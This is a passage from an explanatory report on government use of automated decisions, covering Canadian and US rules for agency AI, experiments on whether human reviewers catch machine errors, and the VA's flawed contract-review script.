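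That evidence has limits, since reviewers may agree with software because it is right. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer will overturn only 2% of its results. A reviewer who overturns none may be careless, or may have had a batch with no errors. An agency that feared a lawsuit could tell staff to reject a few correct results to look independent. A better test would be to slip files with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. Experiments of this kind give reason to doubt that reviewers catch most errors.

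Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool that compares new claims for employment and support allowance, a benefit for people who are too ill to work, with medical profiles. An official then reviews the case and decides. Computer Weekly reports that the department acknowledged in its risk assessment that this review could become less meaningful if officials simply accept the tool's suggestion. Whether a claim gets a human decision or an automated one could then depend on whether the official has time to read the file.

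When budgets are limited, barring software from rejecting people may not protect them. Nowak's model, which ranks households for humanitarian aid, may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. If there are 10,000 households in the queue and money for 3,000, and officials start at the top, nobody will ever read the last 7,000 files. The software has then in effect rejected those households, although no record shows a rejection. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, those households could argue that their place in the queue was the decision.

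Claimants also have trouble finding out whether they have a case. The right to an explanation under the GDPR depends on whether the decision was solely automated, and only the agency knows how long the official spent on the file and what was on the screen. An agency that says "an official decided" can therefore withhold the information that would show whether this was true. Regulators can demand such records, but they have to suspect something first. Article 86 of the AI Act would largely solve this for high-risk systems, because it covers decisions in which an official took part, but an agency can probably dispute that right until December 2027.

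## Restrictions that Canada and the United States set for their own agencies

Canada and the United States restrict their own agencies through internal instructions, which do not need a vote in the legislature. Canada has had such instructions for automated decisions since 2019, and the United States replaced its instructions on AI in 2025. In both countries the executive writes the rules, runs the systems and largely judges its own compliance. Legislatures wrote the European rules, so an agency cannot change them.

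### Canada's questionnaire and its four levels

Canada's rules come from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. It applies whether the software learned its rules or a programmer wrote them, so it would have covered Robodebt's averaging. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts opening an investigation into someone's conduct as a decision, so the directive probably covers many fraud scores too.

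Before a system goes live, the senior official in charge of the programme must complete and publish an impact assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains how the current questionnaire works:

1. The answers to 65 questions about risk produce a raw score of up to 169 points. The likely impact of the decision accounts for 52 of these, and the data for 55.
2. The answers to 41 questions about safeguards produce a separate score of up to 77 points.
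3. If the safeguards earn at least 80% of their maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels.

Each level has its own duties. These are from the text of April 2023:

| Level | Score | Notice | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | None | Software may decide alone | None |
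| II | 26–50% | Plain-language notice | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | Notice and a public description of the system | At least one expert | A person | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Notice and a public description of the system | At least two experts | A person | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain also grows with the level. Agencies must publish an explanation of common results at level I and give an individual explanation with every refusal at the higher levels. In June 2025 the government amended the directive to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The four levels still determine the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026),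 a proposed compliance framework for Canadian organisations.

Level I imposes very few requirements. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that helps prioritise employment insurance files. The system scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, so the department did not have to tell claimants about it or ask an expert to review it.

### How safeguards can remove the human decision

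Suppose a department plans a system to decide on a disability benefit, and its risk answers score 95 points, or 56% of the maximum. This puts the system in level III, where a person must make the final decision. The system stays in level III if its safeguards score 61 of 77 points (79%), but if they score 62 (81%), the department deducts 15% from the risk score. That lowers it to 80.75 points (48%), which puts the system in level II. Under the 2023 duties, the software could then refuse the benefit on its own, and the head of the department would no longer have to approve the system.

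The deduction can do this for any raw score from 51% to about 58%. It can also move a system with a raw score from 76% to about 88% out of level IV, so it no longer needs Treasury Board approval.

A reasonable argument for the deduction is that it encourages departments to build in audit trails, bias checks and routes of appeal, which probably make a system safer. But an audit trail helps someone reconstruct a wrong refusal afterwards, whereas an official who reads the file may prevent it. The refusal does the same damage to the claimant whether the department's safeguards score above or below 80%. It would be more sensible to let good safeguards reduce the paperwork and let the raw score alone determine whether a person must make the decision.

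The weights can also give a low level to a system that could do serious harm. A system with the highest possible scores for impact and type of decision has 60 points, or 36%, which puts it at level II. To reach level III, it needs about 27 more points for its project, design, algorithm and data. A simple calculation that uses little sensitive data may not get those points, even if a mistake would seriously harm the claimant.

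The instructions for unknown answers are harder to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But it rewards ignorance about risks, since a department that has never checked whether people can exploit its system may get the same score as one that checked and found they couldn't.

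### What Canadian departments have published

In 2024, The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 published assessments, five years after the directive began. The government's first public AI register, released in 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 departments, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026). These numbers can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because the register covers all AI systems and the directive covers only those that affect decisions about people. The government compiled the register partly from its answers to information requests and parliamentary questions, which suggests that it had no complete list of its AI systems.

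Limited automation may explain some of the gap. In *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Use in the Government of Canada* (2023), the legal scholar Paul Daly found that technology rarely, if ever, replaced human decisions in the federal administration. This can't explain all of the gap, because the directive also covers software that only assists an official.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department (IRCC). The department told Parliament in *CIMM* (2023) that it had received a perfect compliance score in a government management review and that nobody had found it in breach. The score is evidence that the department followed the procedure, but it is not an outside audit and does not measure how often the software was wrong about an applicant.

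### The American test for high-impact AI

The American rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises federal agencies. Russell Vought (2025), the office's director, told agencies in the memorandum to adopt AI faster and required safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The memorandum was still in force in autumn 2026.

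Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists many purposes for which AI used in this way is presumed to be high-impact, including benefit eligibility, fraud detection, crime forecasting, asylum and hiring. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would not have covered Robodebt.

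An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its effects, monitor the results and train the operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight, seek feedback and, when appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must accept the risk in writing. If a system did not meet these requirements by 3 April 2026, the agency had to stop using it.

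Agencies can escape some or all of these duties in several ways:

- **Reclassification.** An official can decide in writing that a listed use is not high-impact after all, because the output is not a principal basis for the decision.
- **Waiver.** The agency's chief AI officer can drop a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.
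- **Pilot.** A trial of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems. Other policies, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, govern those uses. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the memorandum's requirements for high-impact AI when they use it outside national security systems.

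### The deadline of April 2026

Reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. These are some of the results from FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported compliance for 90 uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
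| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one use, but had not finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; another did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Transportation, Commerce | Published no update |

The duty to stop therefore had some effect, most clearly at Veterans Affairs, but less at Homeland Security, whose systems can lead to detention. In January, Homeland Security had listed Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people by their faces, as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), agents had been using the app since May 2025, although the immigration enforcement agency ICE had not finished its impact assessment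 or set up a way to appeal.

Homeland Security published its safeguards only in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found most of the fields filled in, but some entries had become less informative. The border agency had reclassified an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted its earlier text about safeguards. ICE now described its licence plate tool as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", a one-to-five rating of how likely noncitizens were to abscond, which had been in use since 2019.

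Waivers were rare, and the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with one. It used the waiver to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had already classed the tool as not high-impact.

Agencies that can reclassify an AI use have little reason to ask for a waiver. A waiver normally lifts a particular requirement, and the chief AI officer must renew it every year and send the justification to the budget office within 30 days. Reclassification lifts all the requirements and has no fixed expiry date. The government's 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and agencies had presumed 110 of them to be high-impact and then exempted them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that 12% of all uses kept the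 high-impact label, or about four for every exemption. In January, Homeland Security had nearly as many exempted uses (46) as high-impact ones (51).

### When an output is a principal basis

Homeland Security justified most of its exemptions by claiming that the software only supported a decision. The federal personnel office took a similar view in August 2026, when it advised that AI used to evaluate job applicants is usually not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic provides a separate justification for the decision. The office wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

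The office's position is reasonable for software that drafts job advertisements but less convincing for software that recommends candidates. A manager who reads only the top-ranked files has not reviewed the people further down, and the same problem arises with the queue for humanitarian aid. The memorandum itself states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier rules in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Canada's directive comes close to that test, because it covers any technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgement. A broad test covers more harmless tools, but Canada can put those in level I, where the duties are light. The American system has only one category with extra duties, so whether a tool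 faces them depends on whether an agency applies the label.

### Enforcement, publicity and repeal

The Treasury Board can impose any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows on a department that breaks the directive, and a department cannot start using a level IV system without the Board's approval. The American duty to stop is stricter as written, but it requires no equivalent approval from outside the agency, and the memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a system it should have stopped. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system cannot rely on it alone in court.

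Outside auditors can sometimes check whether an agency has described its AI uses correctly, but only if they choose to look. In February 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Homeland Security did not verify its own descriptions (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

Canada publishes more about each AI system than the United States does, but it covers far fewer systems. A Canadian assessment includes the department's answers and the scores, so critics can dispute specific answers. The American inventory lists thousands of systems, but agencies write their own short entries and can delete them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that some offices are unsure what to report.

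The executive can repeal either set of rules without the legislature. The Biden administration issued the US rules in March 2024 and gave agencies until that December to comply or stop using the AI systems that didn't (Just Security). In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revise them (Akin, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, 2025). The replacement kept many of the safeguards but gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, 16 months after the original deadline. The yearly inventory is more secure because Congress has written it into law. Canada has amended its directive three times, most recently to strengthen it, but always under Liberal governments, so the directive has not yet been through a change of governing party.

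An agency can loosen its own additional rules even more easily. Homeland Security bars itself from using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, but its new policy, which took effect in September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, notes that such a waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress, and never expires. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the budget office's conditions should still protect the minimum safeguards, but they give much less protection to a ban that exists only in the department's own policy.

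### The case for letting the executive restrict itself

Governments can make internal rules quickly. The budget office issued its memorandum 70 days after the president's order, while the AI Act's duties for benefits and policing will not begin until December 2027. Canada had a working questionnaire in 2019 and has revised it as departments gained experience. Officials also know which systems they run and can inspect code and data that legislators never see. Overly burdensome rules, however, make people wait longer for services that software could safely speed up. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a White House statement (2025).

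The main objection is that the people who assess a system's risk want it to go ahead. In Canada, the official who runs the programme is also responsible for the questionnaire. In the United States, the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", yet the same officers certify pilots and grant waivers. Even an honest official whose job is to promote AI is likely to see a borderline system as low-risk, and nobody outside the agency has to agree.

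Some agencies limit their own use of waivers. The US National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to The National Law Review. But this restraint is voluntary, and the agencies whose mistakes can do the most harm have the strongest operational reasons to avoid delay.

A legislature could put a few basic duties into law and leave the details to the executive. Agencies would have to publish every high-risk system, stop those that fail, and let an outside auditor check the classifications. The auditor could work quickly by checking a random sample. If a fifth of the 110 American exemptions were wrong, a sample of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones.

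## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Canada's directive, the American memorandum and the EU's AI Act all rely on a person to check the machine's output, which is the most common restriction on automated decisions. But reviewers miss some errors and overturn some correct results, so review can increase the number of wrong decisions.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer reads every file and corrects 20 of the 50 errors, but also overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which creates 28 or 29 new errors. The agency now has about 58 wrong decisions, slightly more than the 50 it would have had without paying for any reviews.

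Each justified correction removes one error and each mistaken one adds one, so review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the decisions the reviewer overturns were wrong. In the example, about 41% were. To reduce the total, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors must overturn fewer than 2.1% of the correct decisions (20 out of 950). A reviewer who overturns 3% of the correct decisions must catch more than 57% of the errors.

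Review becomes harder to justify as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct results to spoil. The table shows the largest share of correct decisions that a reviewer can overturn before review does more harm than good:

| Software's error rate | Reviewer catches 40% of errors | Reviewer catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
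| 20% | 10% | 20% |

Under these limits, all errors count as equally bad. If wrongly refusing a disability benefit does far more harm than wrongly granting one, an agency could have reviewers read only the refusals. Correcting 20 wrong refusals might then be worth accepting 28 mistaken grants.

### Too much trust and too little

According to a summary of the research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the software did not flag. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

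*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists read about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the rating was right, but 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had invented the ratings, so the experiment shows how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often a real product gives it.

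The effects were milder in an experiment on security decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with moderate knowledge of AI changed their answers in about 25% of cases, compared with 20% for those who knew least and 16% for those who knew most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident in the technology. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so switching was sometimes correct.

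Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier tasks, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also switched their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the system or analyst had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust advice. The academy's training may explain the difference between the groups, but they were surveyed three years apart and the cadets were volunteers.

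By the study's count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The cadets' count covers 516 trials, nearly every easy trial in which they had AI advice, so it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. But mistaken overrides happen in real operations. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

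Reviewers may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group, a tendency called selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in the Netherlands and found it among ordinary citizens, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find it when they repeated the experiment with civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made officials alert to discrimination. Neither group trusted the algorithm more than the expert.

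At the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested human oversight of discriminatory AI advice by having 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from one designed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever AI it came from. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, because the professionals had biases of their own. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that published the findings, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

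Reviewers often cannot see discrimination in a single file. Suppose that software rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of equally qualified men. A reviewer who sees ten of each would see, on average, three rejected women and two rejected men, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Someone who compares thousands of results, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, can detect the pattern, so statistical audits suit this kind of error much better than case-by-case review.

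### Doctors who check a language model

Errors are harder to catch in a language model's advice than in a bare score, because the model gives wrong answers in fluent, well-argued prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested doctors by deliberately inserting errors into ChatGPT's advice. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained errors.

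About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Those with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

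In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant called CORA, which searches medical texts and cites its sources. They gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

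So the software was a useful adviser to the doctors. Whether the doctors were useful reviewers of the software is a separate matter, and the study's counts make it possible to work out:

| Who answered | Wrong answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 128 |
| CORA alone | 92 |

The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, a detection rate of 34%. But they also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, or about 10%. At that detection rate, their review would have reduced the total number of errors only if they had spoiled fewer than about 5% of CORA's right answers. On these particular questions, CORA alone would have produced fewer wrong answers.

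That comparison favors CORA, though, because the questions came from public test collections that the underlying model may have seen in training, and nobody had a real patient to examine. On open-ended questions about newly published cases, a model from the same family using CORA's search answered only 62% correctly.

The citations helped the doctors correct their own mistakes but also led them to accept some of CORA's. When CORA was right and they were wrong, the doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the harder questions may also have produced the more convincing citations. Still, a citation that looks relevant seems to make reviewers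 more likely to accept a wrong answer.

In other trials, too, people often failed to improve on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, AI help improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came as a first or a second opinion, but doctors with AI help did not reliably beat the AI alone.

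### Caseworkers and judges

Welfare casework is a closer parallel to government decisions. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules. A control group worked without a chatbot, and the others saw suggestions from simulated chatbots whose accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

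Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly when working alone and 76% with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate. Copying every suggestion would have given them at least 96%, so they rejected many correct ones. On the hardest questions, their accuracy rose only from 22% to 65% even when every suggestion was correct. They also trusted wrong suggestions, which cut their accuracy by two-thirds on the easiest questions, which they usually answered correctly alone.

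The caseworkers were not allowed to look anything up, and the questions were harder than much of their daily work. An official who could consult the rulebook would probably do better. But the experiment is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, since a reviewer who often rejects correct answers does more harm as the chatbot improves.

The largest trial involved judges working on real cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the national total, to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches and cites Pakistani law, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. A court district with a typical share of trained users resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals per resolved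 case fell slightly.

The written rulings also seemed to improve. The Decoder reports that rulings by the trained judges were rated better in 59% of comparisons, against 42% in the control group. A language model did the rating, and it agreed with two Pakistani lawyers about as often as they agreed with each other. It might still give higher ratings to prose polished by another language model.

These results are good evidence that the assistant was useful, but they reveal little about whether the judges caught its mistakes, because the researchers did not count how many of JudgeGPT's answers were wrong or how many wrong answers reached a ruling. Appeal rates, like the review figures in Australian aged care, miss the errors that nobody challenges. According to PYMNTS, two judges in the United States acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft court orders that contained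 errors.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. These laws assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which he says nobody has established. The promise of a reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When the software harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer for not stopping it.

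The complaint about blame is strongest where the reviewer had no real chance to prevent the error. In an interview quoted in *Green* (Hindi, 2025), Green says reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. Australia's aged care delegates are in an even weaker position because they cannot override the funding level. The complaint is weaker for a judge who signs a draft without checking its citations, because the judge had the authority and the duty to check them.

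Green proposes that an agency should have to prove that its form of oversight works before relying on it. This is more demanding than the European test of meaningful involvement, because a reviewer could have the necessary authority and information and still miss most errors.

The main objection to the proposal is that it could hold software to a standard the existing office has never met. If officials working alone get half of the difficult questions wrong, as Gosciak's caseworkers did, software with mediocre review may still be an improvement. If it is, waiting for proof would leave people with the worse service. Laboratory results are also a poor guide to offices where staff know the rules and can telephone a claimant.

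Both points are reasons to test the options side by side in the office that will use them, and the test need not be large. An agency could ask independent experts to re-examine 200 machine results that its reviewers overturned. If clearly more than half of those results were wrong, review is reducing errors. The agency could also plant files with known errors to measure how many its reviewers miss. If they caught 40 out of 100, the true detection rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. That is precise enough to decide whether the agency can honestly call review a safeguard, so Green's demand for proof seems reasonable, at least for decisions that can take away someone's income or liberty.

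### What helps reviewers

Human review can work well, as it did in a trial where eight pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI model's predictions, four weeks apart. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that with AI help, a wrong diagnosis became right in 477 of 5,264 readings, while accuracy got worse in only 32. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and in only 12 of those did a pathologist adopt the wrong prediction in a way that met the study's definition of harm.

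One likely reason is that the pathologists had independent information. They could look at the tissue itself, whereas the doctors who used CORA had a written question and sources the assistant chose. A benefits reviewer needs similar independent evidence, such as payslips that the software did not process. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics whose results are consistent with this explanation. Analysts could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors had not copied the chatbot's assessments, though they may have ignored them.

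Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces overreliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. It is only a partial remedy. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all answered first, but when CORA contradicted a correct answer with a wrong one, they still abandoned their own answer in 17 of 48 cases.

Explanations of a system's output help reviewers catch errors less dependably than lawmakers tend to assume. They can make people trust the system more, and they reduce overreliance mainly when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. For example, an official can confirm or reject a flagged income figure in seconds if the system links to the claimant's payslip and marks the disputed figure, but a paragraph on why the income "appears inconsistent" gives the official little to check.

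Studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on machines. In one of the trials that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors using GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. Agencies that automate to save staff time will be reluctant to spend that time on review, so they need to choose which files to read.

In the earlier example, suppose that 40 of the 50 errors fall among 200 complicated cases. An equally skilled reviewer who reads only those cases would correct 16 errors and wrongly change about five correct results. That would leave 39 wrong decisions instead of 58, and the reviewer could spend five times as long on each file. With that extra time, the reviewer would probably also catch more than 40% of the errors.

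Software can help reviewers pick out doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six patients, three of them with deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, which combined ratings from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1 to 14 points. The method fails when all three models share a misconception, because the light stays green and gives the reviewer a new reason not to check.

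Training has a mixed record. Twenty hours of it did not protect the doctors in the 2025 trial from machine errors, but West Point cadets did better than the public, perhaps partly because of their education. In Pakistan, training specific to JudgeGPT led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where an invented answer is harder to detect. Teaching people which tasks not to give the machine may work better than telling them to be vigilant.

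Reviewers also need the authority to disagree and a reason to use it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research showing that people who expect to answer for a decision show less automation bias. The professionals in the Commission's experiment said in interviews that they put their company's interests above fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override a recommendation. Counting overrides against staff, or expecting them to review 60 files an hour, pressures them to agree with the system.

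Planted errors can help ensure that these conditions are met in practice. The medical trials used them to measure reviewers only once, so the trials do not prove that regular use would make people more careful. But an agency that plants a few errors every month would at least notice when its reviewers stop catching them, and could reduce the caseload or suspend the software before real claimants are harmed. Staff should know about the practice, and a planted file must never lead to a real payment or refusal.

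## A language model that reviewed contracts for US veterans' services

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, used a language model to help choose contracts to cancel, and there too human review was the main safeguard. In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA had about 76,000 contracts. On 17 March the software engineer Sahil Lavingia started work there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia had no experience in government or health care and no formal training in AI. By the next day he had written a script, partly with AI help, that asked a language model whether each contract was "munchable", his word for one the VA could cancel. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, and reported on them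 in June 2025.

### How the script judged a contract

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the main instructions. The process had four steps:

1. The script cut off each document after 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words by ProPublica's estimate.
2. The model extracted ten details from this opening text, including the supplier and the total value. Its instructions were to write "Not found" for anything missing.
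3. The model read the same opening text again and judged whether the contract was munchable.
4. Lavingia gave VA staff a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

The instructions for the third step ranked services by their distance from patients. The model was to spare direct care, such as bedside nursing, and consultants whose work VA employees could not take over. It was to flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any service that VA employees could easily provide. The longer lists that followed conflicted with each other. One spared the maintenance of critical medical equipment, while another marked for cancellation "healthcare technology management", the hospital term for maintaining such equipment.

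The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including internet service for VA offices, which the model classed as several layers removed from patient care. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

### What staff did with the list

Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review", and the VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and an internal email from that period limited each defence to 255 characters, about 40 words. These limits may not have applied to the script's list, but they suggest that a VA review could be superficial.

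The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts. ProPublica found that at least two dozen of them were on the script's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. Staff may have cancelled these contracts for other reasons, and the VA withheld the details that would show why. The evidence that the script was faulty is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it caused harm. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, ProPublica reported.

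The VA called the review a "commonsense precedent". It promised to have a contingency plan before canceling services to veterans or work it could not do itself. Lavingia conceded that the code had flaws and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He blamed the flaws partly on a lack of time and proper tools, and said staff had later corrected the wrong values.

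He also said that nobody could have reviewed so many contracts by hand in 30 days. At 20 minutes each, 76,000 contracts would take about 25,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for 150 people. The VA had nearly 500,000 employees, so this may have been possible, though a complicated contract needs far more than 20 minutes. Software that sorted the contracts first could have saved a lot of this work if it had been reliable.

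### Restrictions on a model that gives advice

The model could not take into account text it was not given, and the first few pages of a contract often contain only summary information. A script can enforce *complete inputs* by splitting a long contract into parts and withholding any result until the model has read them all, though the model can still overlook a clause. The script also has to fetch the current version, because the model sometimes received an outdated contract. Reading 100,000 characters costs roughly ten times as much as reading 10,000. The experts who examined the code noted that OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA had already contracted for.

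A *required source* for each claim would have caught many of the false values. Under this rule, the model must return the exact sentence that contains each figure, and an ordinary program rejects the figure if that sentence is not in the contract. This catches invented numbers, but not the irrelevant figures that the model sometimes picked from the page. The script could also have looked up contract values in USASpending, a public government database, instead of using a language model. Counting repeated values would have revealed the 1,100 contracts listed at $34 million each. Requiring sources means that staff must resolve every mismatch. The rule also works badly for judgements that depend on a whole document, because no single sentence supports them.

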